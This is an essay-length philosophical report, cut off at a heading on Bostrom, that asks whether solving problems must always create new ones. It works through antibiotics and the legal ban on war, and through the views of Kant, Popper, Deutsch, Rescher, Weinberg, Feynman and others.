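# Does solving problems always create new ones? Knowledge, moral advance and the limits of the pattern

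## What the claim says and what counts as a new problem

The claim that solving problems always creates new ones means that every discovery and every moral advance brings further problems, so progress never leads to a state without any. The outlawing of war is a good example. Until the early twentieth century, international law let states wage war freely. Nolte and Randelzhofer (2012) point out in *Article 51*, a commentary on the self-defence clause of the United Nations Charter, that governments therefore needed no justification for doing so. Once states had renounced war, self-defence became almost the only lawful ground for fighting alone, and governments now invoke it for nearly every unilateral use of force. Hurd (2016) adds in *The permissive power of the ban on war* that all sides in a conflict often claim self-defence and that states have stretched its meaning since 1945. As a result,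 people now argue far more about what counts as self-defence than they did when war was legal.

Whether this is an instance of a general law or just a striking case depends on what "problem", "progress" and "new" mean.

A problem is either a question that someone has reason to answer or a state of affairs that someone has reason to change. The physicist David Deutsch draws a similar distinction in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in the blog post *on importance of problems* (2023). He separates threats from problems "in the benign sense", which are errors, gaps and inconsistencies in people's knowledge, including their moral knowledge. Either kind of problem can exist before anyone notices it, since a person can have a reason to answer a question or change something without being aware of it.

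Progress here means solving problems. People solve a problem when they answer a question correctly, or more nearly correctly than before, or when they change a state of affairs they had reason to change. This covers morals as well as knowledge. A society may recognize that a practice it had accepted is wrong, which is an answer, or it may end the practice, which is a change. The ban on war was an attempt at both. Progress in this sense need not leave things better on balance. If an advance counted as progress only when no serious trouble followed, the definition would settle much of the dispute before anyone had looked at a case.

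### Antibiotics as a worked case

An advance can bring a new problem in four ways, and the history of antibiotics contains all of them. The bacteriologist Alexander Fleming described how that history began in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945). In 1928 he noticed that a mould had contaminated one of his plates of staphylococci and that the bacterial colonies around it were dissolving. He isolated the mould and found that it produced a substance that stopped many of the most common human pathogens from growing and did no more harm to white blood cells than the broth the mould grew in. Fleming tried and failed to concentrate the substance. About a decade later Howard Florey and Ernst Chain succeeded, and it became a drug.

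A raised question is one that nobody could ask until somebody had answered an earlier one. Before 1928 nobody could ask how penicillin kills bacteria, because nobody knew the substance existed. Chemists first had to work out the molecule's structure, and they proposed several wrong ones before reaching the right one in the 1940s (Christensen 2021, *Drugs That Changed Society*). The molecule contains a strained ring of four atoms that makes it unusually reactive, and it binds to the enzymes that build the bacterial cell wall. This answer raised the further question of why a cell bursts when it can no longer build its wall. The classical explanation is that bacteria also carry enzymes called autolysins, which cut the wall open for growth and division, and that these run out of control once building stops. Nearly a century after penicillin's discovery, the question of how it kills bacteria is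 still only partly answered. A 2019 research paper, *A switch in surface polymer biogenesis triggers growth-phase-dependent and antibiotic-induced bacteriolysis*, described knowledge of how the bursting starts as relatively slight. The 2026 review *Persistent Gaps in the Ultimate Mechanisms of Antimicrobial-Induced Bacterial Killing* finds the classical explanation too simple for many species, since some burst readily while others, with their wall-building enzymes blocked to a similar degree, keep their shape or die without bursting.

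Antibiotics also exposed a problem, meaning that they made one that already existed visible or pressing. Gruenberg (1977), in *The Failures of Success*, began with a remark in William Osler's 1904 medical textbook that people rarely die of the disease they suffer from, because an infection kills them first. The sulfa drugs of the late 1930s, and then penicillin, prevented these early deaths but left the underlying disease unchanged. Psychiatrists screened a population of about 2,500 in southern Sweden in 1947 and again in 1957, and found 24 people over sixty with senile dementia in the first survey and 48 in the second. All of the first group were dead within six years, whereas five of the second group were still alive after ten. Gruenberg concluded that the average case now lasted at least twice as long.

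Those numbers are small, and antibiotics were not the only thing lengthening lives. Christensen's figures for Denmark show infectious diseases causing 72 percent of deaths in the late 1870s, 15 percent in 1920 and 4 percent in 1945, so most of the fall came before penicillin was on general sale, and much of it was due to sanitation and better living standards. But the mechanism is hardly in doubt. Mangalam, Fabianiak and Cense (2026), in *The success-failure inversion in modern medicine*, explain it in terms of conditional probability. A person who dies of a heart attack at 65 has practically no chance of developing Alzheimer's disease, while a person who lives to 85 has a chance of roughly 30 to 35 percent. They cite projections that the number of people with dementia will rise from about 57 million in 2019 to about 153 million in 2050, mostly because populations are ageing. They insist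 that the longer lives are a gain, and attribute the failure to research institutions that have not adapted to them. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* quotes a US government report that already described chronic diseases as the country's predominant health problems in 1968.

Gruenberg's list of "failures" also includes the longer survival of people with Down's syndrome. Whether this counts as a new problem depends on how we define one. For the people themselves, the fact that more of them live past childhood is plainly a solution. If there is a problem, it is that they and their families then don't get what they need.

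A side effect is a problem that the solution itself causes. With antibiotics this is resistance, and Fleming warned of it in the same lecture. He reported that it was easy to make microbes resistant in the laboratory by exposing them to doses too small to kill them, and that the same thing had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving streptococci become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of a pneumonia that the drug can no longer treat. Resistance spreads by selection, because penicillin kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the survivors to multiply. The 2026 review *Penicillin-Binding Protein-4 (PBP4) of Staphylococcus aureus and Its Role in β-Lactam Resistance* reports that *Staphylococcus aureus*, the species on Fleming's plate, has since developed resistance to virtually every available antibiotic.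 It also attributes more than a million deaths in 2019 to the species, but that total includes infections that the drugs could have cured, so it overstates the harm from resistance alone.

An exposed problem and a side effect can look similar, since without antibiotics there would be fewer cases of dementia as well as less resistance. Dementia is an exposed problem because antibiotics do not cause it, but prevent earlier deaths, so more people live long enough to develop it. Resistance is a side effect because resistant strains spread when people use the drugs.

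A shifted standard is the least tangible of the four. Something that people once accepted comes to count as a problem because worse things have gone. According to Vincent and Amalberti's 2015 article *Safety in healthcare is a moving target*, people in the 1980s still regarded infections caught in hospital as unfortunate but inevitable. Regulators and the public now treat them as failures of care. The same has happened more recently with pressure ulcers, falls and blood clots, and in Britain, after an inquiry into one group of hospitals, with dehydration and malnutrition on the wards. The example fits the definition imperfectly, because the disappearance of worse things is probably only part of the explanation. Vincent and Amalberti attribute the change largely to better knowledge of how infections spread and how to prevent them, together with public and regulatory pressure. Patients always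 had reason to want to avoid infection, but they gained a reason to complain once staff could prevent it.

The last kind is the displaced problem, which is the old problem in a new form and does not count as new. If penicillin cures a patient's pneumonia and a month later the patient dies of a different bacterium that penicillin does not affect, infection has still killed the patient. Fleming had produced something similar on a disc of paper planted with a mixture of staphylococci and *B. violaceus*, a pigmented species insensitive to penicillin. Beyond the mould's reach, the staphylococci completely suppressed *B. violaceus*. Close to the mould, the staphylococci were gone and *B. violaceus* grew luxuriantly. Real cases usually involve more than one kind of problem. The 2021 article *Antibiotic resistance during and beyond COVID-19* describes a growing population of frail old people who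 are often infected by opportunist bacteria with accumulating resistance. When such a patient dies, the frailty is an exposed problem, the resistance is a side effect, and the death from infection is a displaced problem.

Displaced problems are left out of the count because otherwise a change of wording would be enough to prove the claim. If the solved problem was "death from staphylococci", then every later death from some other bacterium is a new problem. If it was simply "death", medicine has never solved anything and nothing that follows can be new. A problem should instead be described in terms of people's reason for wanting it solved. Patients wanted to survive infection and did not much care which species caused it. By that test, a patient dying of resistant staphylococci has the same problem as patients who died of infection in 1920. The resistance is new, because it gives doctors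 reason to do things that no doctor in 1920 had reason to do, such as holding back an effective drug. The same test applies to the ban on war, because arguments about which wars are acceptable are ancient, as Hurd notes, and some of the present quarrel over self-defence may be the old one in legal terms.

### Often, always, must

The claim that solving problems creates new ones may mean only that it often does, which antibiotics make plausible and hardly anyone would deny. The claim that it always does is riskier, because a single advance that created no new problem would refute it. Such an advance is hard to confirm, though. Nobody in 1937 could have known the Swedish figures of 1957, and an advance that seems free of problems today may turn out to cause one in twenty years.

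The claim that solving problems must create new ones is different in kind, because it means that an exception is impossible. No number of examples can establish that; it takes an argument about what knowledge is or what the world is like. Antibiotics suggest that one argument will have trouble covering all four routes. Resistance arose because bacteria vary and multiply quickly. If they did not, penicillin would have been just as great an advance, without its worst side effect. Shifted standards do not seem inevitable either, since Vincent and Amalberti observe that the idea of harm in civil aviation has stayed the same however much the technology has improved. Raised questions are the best candidate for necessity, because they come from the answer itself and do not depend on particular facts about microbes or hospitals.

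Deutsch's claim that "there will always be problems" is different from the claim that solving problems always creates new ones. Deutsch's claim would be true if the old problems were endless, even if no solution ever created a new one.

The claim about rate, that more problems arise than people solve, is separate from all of these. Suppose that *P* problems are open, and that an advance solves *s* of them and brings *r* new ones. Then *P* − *s* + *r* remain. The "always" claim is that *r* is at least 1 every time. If that is true, no advance can bring the number down to zero, but the number need not grow. If each advance solves three problems, or as many as are left, and brings one, then ten open problems fall to one and stay there. The claim about rate requires that *r* exceed *s* on average, which could be true even if "always" were false. If each advance solved one problem, and half of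 them brought nothing new while the other half brought ten, the number of open problems would grow.

Nobody keeps such a tally, and shifting standards would distort one. Vincent and Amalberti discuss a series of Dutch studies in which reviewers searched patient records for injuries caused by care. The rate rose from 4.1 percent in 2004 to 6.2 percent in 2008, possibly because staff were documenting more, while the rate of preventable injuries barely changed. By 2012 preventable injuries had fallen by about 30 percent after adjustment, a drop that just missed statistical significance. As more kinds of injury come to be considered preventable, real improvement becomes harder to see in the numbers, and the count of problems may rise even as care gets better. A count also doesn't measure how large the problems are.

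The claim can also be universal in two senses. It can cover every subject, including mathematics and morals as well as medicine, so a single field in which people could answer every question and find none left over would be an exception. It can also cover every being capable of solving problems, whatever its mind, needs or institutions. The claim could hold in one sense but not the other. Beings who never grew used to improvements would not shift their standards, but they would still breed resistant bacteria if they treated their infections with penicillin. The universal claim is that the pattern holds in both senses.

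Three views follow from these distinctions. The first, which the philosopher Karl Popper did much to shape, is that every solution must raise new problems because of the nature of knowledge. The second is that people can bring inquiry to an end. The third is that the pattern is real but comes from human minds and institutions. Defenders of these views disagree about whether the pattern is necessary, whether any subject escapes it, and whether minds quite unlike ours would encounter it too.

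## The view that every solution must raise new problems

Most philosophers who have argued that solutions must create new problems meant that answers raise new questions. Nicholas Rescher's *Epistemology* (2003) traces this idea to Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century. Popper later stated it most bluntly, and Deutsch extended it to everything people can know. Rescher used the logic of questions to try to explain why inquiry works this way.

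### Kant's principle and its exceptions

Kant stated the principle in his *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783, English edition 1912), a short guide to his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He wrote that "every answer given on principles of experience begets a fresh question". His examples were how long the world has existed, how large it is, and whether there is freedom in it or only natural necessity. He thought such questions never end because everything we find in experience depends on something else. If we explain a flood by heavy rain, and the rain by a mass of warm, wet air, we can still ask what caused the air mass. Kant had already written in the first preface to the *Critique* that reason's work "must remain ever incomplete" because new questions never cease.

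The words "on principles of experience" are a restriction that is easy to overlook. Kant believed that people could finish metaphysics, which he understood as a complete account of the concepts and principles that reason supplies without help from experience. Once they had this account, no later discovery could add to it and there would be "no ground to raise further questions". He thought this was possible because reason has the sources of this knowledge in itself, so a careful thinker can list them all, whereas a physicist depends on what nature happens to show.

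In a later chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant makes a broader claim. He argues that every question must have an answer people can find in three subjects: pure mathematics, pure ethics and what he calls transcendental philosophy, the study of what reason contributes to knowledge. In these subjects, he says, the concept that enables us to ask a question must also enable us to answer it. A botanist who asks why a plant flowers in May has to look at the plant and may never find out, but someone who asks whether a circle's diameter and circumference are in a ratio of whole numbers is asking about things that exist only as mathematicians conceive them. Kant mentions Johann Heinrich Lambert's proof that there is no such ratio, and treats it as a perfectly good answer. In ethics, he reasons that nobody can have a duty they are unable to know about, so people must be able to know in every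 case what is right and wrong.

In this report's terms, Kant regarded all three as closed subjects. But a subject may never run out of questions even if every one of them can be answered. Kant saw mathematics this way, since he says in the *Prolegomena* that the possibility of new mathematical discoveries is infinite. So on his view only finished metaphysics, and not mathematics, is an exception to the claim that answers bring new questions. (Logicians have since proved that some mathematical theories settle every question in their own language and that others never can.) His argument about ethics also leaves room for new questions, since a change such as antibiotic resistance can give doctors choices that nobody has faced before.

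Kant also saw that some of the new questions are mistaken. One example is whether the world had a beginning. If it had none, nobody working back through its past step by step could take in the whole. If it had one, we must ask what came before. Kant advises that when both answers lead to nonsense, we should check whether the question rests on a "groundless presupposition". He thought this one did, because it treats the world as a whole as an object that someone could experience. Showing this solves the problem without giving the answer the questioner wanted.

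### Popper and Deutsch

Popper accepted the principle without the exceptions. In his lecture *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance* (1960) he argued that neither observation nor reason has any authority, and that every claim is open to criticism wherever it comes from. He thought Kant had failed to apply this attitude to science because Newton's physics had passed such severe tests that it looked final, and that Einstein later showed that even so successful a theory may be wrong. If reason has no authority, nobody can rely on it to complete a subject. The last of the lecture's ten theses is that "Every solution of a problem raises new unsolved problems", and more of them the deeper the problem and the bolder the solution.

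Popper's reason is that our knowledge can only be finite, while our ignorance must be infinite. This supports only the weaker claim that there will always be problems, since they could all have been there from the start. Popper also says that the more we learn, the more "conscious, specific, and articulate" our knowledge of our own ignorance becomes. Rescher (2014), in *A paradox of cognition*, likewise writes of the growing realization of how much we do not know. If a solution only makes people notice ignorance they already had, it exposes a problem rather than creating one.

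A scheme that Popper used in later work gives the thesis better support. He wrote it as

P1 → TT → EE → P2

P1 is the problem someone starts from. TT is a tentative theory, a guess at the solution. EE is error elimination, in which people test and criticize the guess, and P2 is the problem they face afterwards. Research on how penicillin kills bacteria follows this sequence. Researchers asked why the bacteria burst (P1) and proposed that autolysins were responsible (TT). Comparisons between species exposed the limits of that explanation (EE), and researchers now have to explain why species differ (P2). Popper stressed that the sequence is not circular, because P2 generally differs from P1.

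The scheme describes what usually happens when criticism finds a fault, but it is less clear why there must be a P2 when criticism finds none. Popper would answer that we have no criterion of truth, so surviving a test never proves that a theory is correct. He quotes the Greek poet Xenophanes, who wrote that even a man who happened to utter the final truth would not know it. But the man could still have uttered it. Popper's fallibilism, the view that any belief may turn out to be wrong, therefore implies that people can never be certain they have finished, but it leaves open the possibility that they have.

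In the same lecture Popper describes a case in which each answer does raise more questions. *The Times* reports that the Prime Minister is returning to London early, and a sceptic insists on tracing the report to its ultimate source. The editor says that the Prime Minister's office telephoned. The sceptic asks who took the call, and how that person knew that the voice belonged to an official. Every witness relies on prior knowledge of people, places and language, so the need for further steps grows, in Popper's words, "in snowball-like fashion". He thinks the procedure is misguided. A sensible person with a friend in the Prime Minister's office would ring the friend, and if the friend confirmed the report, "that is that". The sceptic's questions are meaningful, but if a problem is a question that someone has reason to answer, most of these questions are not problems. Popper's example shows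 that it is much easier to prove that questions never end than that problems never end.

Deutsch goes further than Popper. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he writes that "It is inevitable that we face problems, but no particular problem is inevitable" (quoted in Eliason's reader's notes, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*). He adds that problems are soluble with the right knowledge, and that people who have it could achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid. In Horgan's interview *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* he says that world peace is possible, because all evils come from lack of knowledge and only the laws of physics can stop us from creating more knowledge. Yet he also says that "the world will never be perfected" and that deeper theories will always reveal still deeper problems. He calls himself an opponent of utopianism because he thinks progress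 comes only through piecemeal and tentative improvements.

Deutsch holds that problems are inevitable because all knowledge contains error. People solve a problem by creating new knowledge, which has errors of its own, and an error in people's knowledge is a problem in his benign sense. These problems are new because the errors did not exist before the solution did. Correcting them takes more new knowledge, which will also contain errors. Each problem is still soluble, because people can always correct any particular error.

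Deutsch allows no exception for the subjects Kant considered closed. In Naval's interview *Deutsch Files II*, he says that relying on pure reason led Kant to "rather silly conclusions". In *Deutsch Files III*, he denies that mathematical proof stands on a different level from the rest of our conjectural knowledge. He also thinks the pattern holds for any being that can create knowledge, human or not, so his claim is universal in both senses.

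Deutsch's argument is better than the appeal to infinite ignorance, because it ties the new problem to the solution. But it needs a stronger premise than fallibilism. People who felt certain have often been wrong, which is good evidence that any belief may contain an error, whereas Deutsch's argument requires that every belief does contain one. Popper was more careful, at least in his 1960 lecture, where he says that *most* of our theories are false.

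Simple answers are hard to fit into Deutsch's view. Suppose a nurse asks whether there is any penicillin left in the cupboard, and a colleague checks and says there are six vials. If there are six, it is difficult to see where the error is. Deutsch might say that even this answer is imperfectly stated, as he says of Popper's theory of knowledge in another interview with Naval. Perhaps the colleague did not specify exactly what counts as a vial. But nobody has any reason to improve on the statement, so the imperfection is not a problem. *Deutsch's Law* (2004), written for a collection of short "laws" by scientists and other thinkers, proposes that "Every problem that is interesting is also soluble" and that the difference between interesting and boring problems is, in the long run, objective. Deutsch could therefore say that trivial errors are boring and leave them out. But then he would have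 to show that every solution contains at least one interesting error, and human fallibility in general does not show that.

### Rescher's logic of questions

Rescher starts from a question's presuppositions, which are what must be true for the question to have a true answer. "Why did the patient recover?" presupposes that the patient recovered. If the patient died, every direct answer is wrong. According to Rescher, a question arises at a given time if people can meaningfully ask it then because they accept all its presuppositions, and it dissolves when they stop accepting one of them.

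The questions people ask therefore change with what they believe. Physicists once asked what the luminiferous ether was made of and how it was structured, since they believed that light needed such a medium to travel in. When they gave up the ether, they dropped these questions without answering them. Newton's mechanics likewise removed the question of what keeps a body moving at a steady speed in a straight line, because in his theory nothing has to. Rescher says in *Question Dynamics* that changes in knowledge also supply presuppositions for new questions, so people in one era may solve a question that people in another could not have posed.

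His argument is easier to assess in a slightly more formal version. Let *K* be everything that a group of inquirers accepts at some time. The steps are then:

1. A question arises for *K*, and is open, when *K* entails its presupposition but does not entail any answer to it.
2. When the inquirers answer a question, they add the answer to *K*. The enlarged *K* entails things that the old one did not.
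3. Some of these are presuppositions of questions that did not arise before.
4. At least one of the new questions is open, so whenever the inquirers close one question they open another.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Nicholas Rescher* describes his position as the view that each newly answered question adds a presupposition for "at least one more open question". In *Epistemology*, Rescher calls this Kant's Principle and limits it to factual or scientific questions, which keeps part of Kant's own restriction.

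Rescher's most vivid example, in *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), is that Julius Caesar could not have known his sword contained tungsten. However intelligent he was, nobody at the time had the idea of tungsten. Chemists isolated the metal in 1783. A curator can now ask whether a Roman sword contains any and, if tests find some, how much there is and whether it was in the ore by chance or the smith chose that ore because it made better blades. Each of these questions depends on the answer to the one before it. Rescher concludes, in a passage that First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes, that the issues of future science lie partly beyond our present horizons. We can expect new questions without being able to say what they will be.

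If the principle is true, there will be open questions at every stage of inquiry, but it does not follow that any question will stay open for ever. Rescher points out that every question people can ask today might be answered later, by which time there would be others. This is close to Deutsch's view that problems are inevitable but no particular problem is.

The principle also does not imply that science is losing ground. Rescher illustrates this with invented figures in which the questions on the agenda grow from 100 to 1,000 and then to 10,000, while the unanswered share falls from a half to a quarter and then to an eighth. The number of unanswered questions therefore rises from 50 to 250 to 1,250. Scientists in this example are getting closer to the end if we look at the share of questions left unanswered, but not if we look at the number. The principle is compatible with both the falling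 share and the rising number. Rescher's law of logarithmic returns, about how slowly knowledge grows with information, is a separate claim about pace.

### The missing premise

A simple count seems to show how solving one problem can raise many more. Suppose doctors have ten drugs and want to know how each pair interacts. With *n* drugs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten drugs give 45 possible questions. If chemists produce an eleventh drug, there are 55, because the new drug might interact with any of the old ones. The number of three-drug combinations rises from 120 to 165. These are real problems, since patients often take several medicines and some combinations may be dangerous.

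However, the number of pairs grows only when a new drug arrives. If a trial shows that the third and seventh drugs are safe together, the doctors have answered one of their 55 questions without adding a pair. They may then ask something else about the result, such as why the two drugs don't interfere with each other, but the number of pairs doesn't guarantee that they will. If nobody produced a twelfth drug, the doctors could in principle answer all 55 questions.

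Even when something new does arrive, whether the pairs it adds leave open questions depends on the kind of thing it is. Suppose we have ten stones instead of ten drugs, and want to know which of each pair is heavier. There are again 45 pairs, and an eleventh stone makes 55. But if we have already weighed the first ten, weighing the eleventh settles all ten new comparisons. Drugs are different because knowing everything about each one separately does not usually tell us how two of them will interact.

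Caesar's sword is another example. If the laboratory finds tungsten in it, the curator can ask how the tungsten got there, but that question does not arise if the laboratory finds none. The curator may still wonder about other metals, but could have done so before the test. Positive answers raise more new questions than negative ones, and an argument that *every* answer raises a new question has to cover negative answers too.

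Steps 1 to 3 establish that answers can open new questions. To show that they must, Rescher needs a further premise, which we can call the surplus premise: whenever inquirers add an answer *a* to their body of knowledge *K*, there is some question whose presupposition follows from *K* and *a* together but not from *K* alone, and which *K* and *a* together do not answer. For that question to count as a problem, someone must also have reason to answer it. The surplus premise is a claim about how much any answer leaves unexplained, and it does not follow from the definition of a question or a presupposition.

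Rescher comes close to denying the premise himself. In a different chapter of *Epistemology*, he says that scientists could in theory answer all the questions that their own science allows to arise. The answer that completed the set would then raise no new questions. But he thinks such completeness might reflect only "a deficiency of imagination", an accidental balance between questions and answers that deeper probing would upset. He also argues that scientists could never confirm it. To check that a physical theory covers every possible interaction, physicists would need to know which interactions are possible, and they would have to get that from the theory they were checking.

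These are good reasons to doubt that science will ever be complete, but they change the argument. If scientists had no open questions left and then found new ones by probing deeper, the new questions would come from a fresh observation or a new concept rather than from their last answer. The principle then becomes a prediction about what remains to be discovered, which is plausible for physics and medicine and much less so for small, fixed subjects. Rescher's example of such a subject is the 1995 Boston telephone directory, whose contents a person could know completely, "nonrelationally, at least". The qualification matters because we could ask endless questions about relations among the entries, such as whether the sum of all the numbers is divisible by seven. But the directory already fixes the answer, so the question is not open for a body of knowledge that includes the whole directory,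 even if nobody has done the sum or has much reason to.

One defence of the surplus premise appeals to the question "why?". Whatever answer *a* someone gives, we can ask why *a* is true, and that question presupposes *a*. Kant's principle amounts to a defence of this kind. If everything in experience depends on something else, then every answer from experience leaves its own cause unexplained. But a why-question also presupposes that there is a reason to find, and Rescher gives a case in which physicists reject that presupposition. Quantum theory gives the probability that an atom of californium, a radioactive element, will decay in a given period, but rules out the question of what caused one atom to decay after exactly 32.53 days and not a day or two later. Someone who measures the time has learned something new, and the obvious next question does not arise. Physicists who hope for a deeper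 theory may disagree, but either way the defence depends on what the world is like.

Deutsch's premise that every answer contains an error would also be enough to support the view that every solution must raise new problems, and it covers all subjects and all kinds of answer, including negative ones. It would even explain why the californium measurement can still be improved, since no instrument is perfectly exact. But it has the same weakness that the example of the six vials of penicillin showed. Any measurement can be made more precise, but at some point nobody has a reason to do so.

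The same reasoning applies to rules as well as to discoveries. Once governments accept that states may not go to war except in self-defence, they accept the presupposition of a legal question that had little point before, namely whether a particular use of force counts as self-defence. The rule does not settle this for every future war, so the question is open, and governments have strong reasons to care about it. All the conditions hold here because the drafters of the United Nations Charter included an exception and stated it in general terms. A ban with no exception would not have raised the question, but it would have left a state under attack with no lawful way to fight back on its own.

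## The view that inquiry can be finished

Kant thought we can always ask "why?" again, because everything in experience depends on something else. The physicist Steven Weinberg thought this questioning could end. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992) he argued that explanations traced back from any part of nature converge on a few principles of physics, and that physicists may one day reach principles that have no deeper explanation. Scialabba, in *How Things Hang Together*, quotes the passage in which Weinberg calls this "convergent pattern" perhaps the deepest thing scientists have learned.

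### From a piece of chalk to a final theory

Weinberg's example starts with the question of why chalk is white, and *why ask why*, a review of the book, lists the steps. Chalk looks white because it sends back all the colours of visible light about equally. Light arrives in packets of energy, and the atoms in chalk absorb only packets of certain sizes, which visible light does not supply. The sizes are limited because quantum mechanics allows the electrons in an atom only particular energies, so an atom can absorb a packet only if it is exactly the right size to lift an electron from one level to another. The levels depend on the mass and charge of the electron. The standard model, physicists' present theory of elementary particles and the forces between them, describes electrons and light as disturbances in fields, but physicists have to measure the electron's mass and add it to the theory.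 If we then ask why the world consists of these fields with these properties, Weinberg replies that nobody knows; the answer would be the final theory.

Every answer in this chain raises another question, as Kant's principle implies. But people who start by asking why glass is transparent or why the sun shines end up at the same last question. Weinberg gives a biological example in an interview reproduced in The Marginalian's *The Unity of the Universe* (2017). The rules of heredity among dinosaurs depend on biochemistry, which depends on atomic physics, which depends on particle physics. However many questions people start with, they may lead to very few fundamental ones.

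This does not mean that anyone can work out biology from physics. *A few excerpts from Dreams of a Final Theory by Steven Weinberg* (2025) reprints a passage in which Weinberg distinguishes explanation from deduction. Physicists can calculate the chemistry of the hydrogen molecule from quantum mechanics, but most molecules are too complicated for such calculations. He still thinks quantum mechanics explains chemistry, because under its laws atoms cannot behave in any other way. Astronomers were similarly confident that Newton's laws governed the planets before they could calculate how the planets pull on one another.

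The chalk example also shows where the chain of explanation branches into history. Chalk and clear calcite crystals are both calcium carbonate, but natural chalk is white because it consists of tiny grains, mostly the remains of marine algae, whose surfaces scatter light in all directions. Explaining how the grains got there requires the history of life in ancient seas, which no principle of physics contains. Weinberg accepts this. He divides the world into principles and accidents, and says it is pointless to ask for the principle that made a comet hit the earth 65 million years ago.

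Even where lines of explanation converge, they need not reach an end. The sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛, … converges on zero but has no last term. Physicists might likewise go on finding deeper and simpler laws forever. Peebles (2024) points out in *The physicists philosophy of physics* that Popper expected something like this. Popper saw no reason to believe in ultimate explanations, because the more people learn about the laws of nature, the less self-evident these laws look.

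Weinberg needs a way to tell a final principle from one that is merely the deepest so far, and his test is rigidity. In the passages collected in *Notes on: Dreams of a final theory* (Siva, 2015), a final theory would be one that nobody could change slightly without producing absurdities such as infinite energies. Most theories fail this test. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but a physicist can write down a consistent law with a slightly different power and ask why gravity does not follow that one. With a rigid theory, there would be no slightly different version to ask about.

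Even if we had a rigid theory, someone could imagine a completely different world with a rigid theory of its own, and ask why ours is the one that exists. *The Final Theory of Physics* (2017) argues that only a theory with trivial premises could be as final as Weinberg wants. We can ask why any nontrivial premises hold, but it is hard to see how trivial ones could tell us that the world contains electrons. Richard Feynman, who shared a Nobel Prize for the quantum theory of light and electrons, doubted that physicists could derive the whole world from consistency alone, and thought they would have to take the existence of a few things like electrons as given. Weinberg concedes the point in the interview, where he says that "why" questions end with the final theory, but also that we will never know why the laws are as they are.

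These two remarks are compatible if nothing deeper makes the final theory true. Asking why it is true would then be like asking what made Rescher's californium atom decay when it did. So Weinberg's view allows the chain to stop, which the surplus premise rules out, but it does not show that the chain does stop. A 1993 review in the London Review of Books notes that he calls his own belief in a final theory a guess.

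### Discoveries that people make only once

Feynman reached a similar conclusion without relying on convergence. In *Seeking New Laws*, the last lecture in *The Character of Physical Law* (1965), he compares finding the fundamental laws to discovering America, which could happen only once. He was certain that physicists would not keep finding new laws for a thousand years, and he described two ways the search might end. They might find all the laws, so that every calculation agreed with every experiment. Or experiments might become harder and more expensive, so that physicists could account for 99.9 percent of phenomena but always faced one more small disagreement. Each time they explained one, another would turn up, and the process would become slower and less interesting.

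Feynman's second ending is compatible with the claim that every solution creates a new problem, because the new problems keep coming and people stop caring. His reason for ruling out endless new laws, that so many levels would become boring, is also about physicists rather than nature. If a problem is a question that someone has reason to answer, boredom may be enough to finish a subject, at least for those who are bored. But an unexplained disagreement might turn out to matter, in which case somebody did have a reason to pursue it.

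The lecture also contains a case that seemed to go the other way. Physicists wanted to understand the force between neutrons and protons, so they smashed the particles together, and found more than four dozen new ones. Feynman described this as opening "Pandora's box". In 1965, the number of open questions would have suggested that physics was moving away from an end. Physicists have since explained nearly all of these particles as combinations of a few kinds of quark, held together by gluons, and Peebles reports that this theory passes many different tests. A sharp increase in problems can therefore be a step towards having fewer.

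The comparison with America has one weakness. Explorers know that there is no second America because they know the size of the earth and have mapped its surface. Nobody has a comparable way to tell how much remains to be discovered about the laws of nature, and people have misjudged it before. According to the excerpts from Weinberg's book, the Munich professor Philipp von Jolly advised the young Max Planck against physics in 1875, saying that there was nothing left to discover. In 1894 Albert Michelson, who measured the speed of light, thought that physicists had probably firmly established most of the grand underlying principles. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year, and in 1900 Planck himself took the first step towards quantum theory.

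These mistakes show that physicists are poor at recognizing an end, but one might still come. Michelson's position also differed from Weinberg's. In 1894 physicists could not explain why hydrogen gives off light of particular colours or why the elements combine as they do, both everyday facts of chemistry. Today the standard model covers almost everything that happens in a chemistry laboratory, and most of what it leaves out, such as gravity at the scale of particles, is remote from daily life. It also has at least seventeen numbers that physicists must measure because the theory does not fix them, and the reviewer of Weinberg's book in The New York Review of Books thought this outweighed its beauty.

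### Stent and Horgan on the end of science

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent extended the argument beyond physics in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). He pointed out that some subjects have a limited amount to discover. Anatomists can finish describing the human body, as geographers can finish mapping the earth. Stent thought biology was also nearly finished, since biologists had just worked out how genes carry information and had only a few great questions left, among them how life began and how the brain works. He admitted that physics might have no such boundary, but expected its questions to become too remote and costly. He also thought progress would weaken the motive for progress, because people who grow up in comfort have less desire to master nature.

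The science journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that later scientists will refine and apply evolution, the genetic code, quantum mechanics, relativity and the big bang but not overturn them, and that scientists are unlikely to discover anything else as large. He expected those who try to go deeper to produce mostly speculation that no experiment can settle, which he called "ironic science". His main example was string theory, which describes particles as tiny strings vibrating in ten or more dimensions. The strings would be too small for any foreseeable experiment to detect.

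Horgan and Weinberg both expect an end, but Weinberg thinks physicists may reach the answer, whereas Horgan thinks they will probably stop before they do. If Horgan is right, people will still have reason to ask questions such as how the universe began, but will get no further in answering them. His thesis is therefore compatible with the claim that there will always be problems, though it contradicts the idea that each great solution leads to another great problem that people can go on to solve.

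Money is part of the reason. Weinberg wrote his book partly to defend the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993. *Steven Weinberg's Pointless Final Theory* (Horgan, 2025) republishes Horgan's profile of Weinberg and includes a 1995 conversation in which Weinberg calls it a "terrible time for particle physics" because experiments were suggesting so few new ideas. Horgan thinks that string theory now appears to be a dead end and that the search for a final theory has lost its glamour. A European accelerator did find the Higgs particle in 2012, but Siva's notes already describe the absence of any further new particles as a surprise. Physicists cannot yet tell whether the lack of discoveries means that few are left or that the next ones require a machine nobody will pay for.

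### Bostrom's solved world

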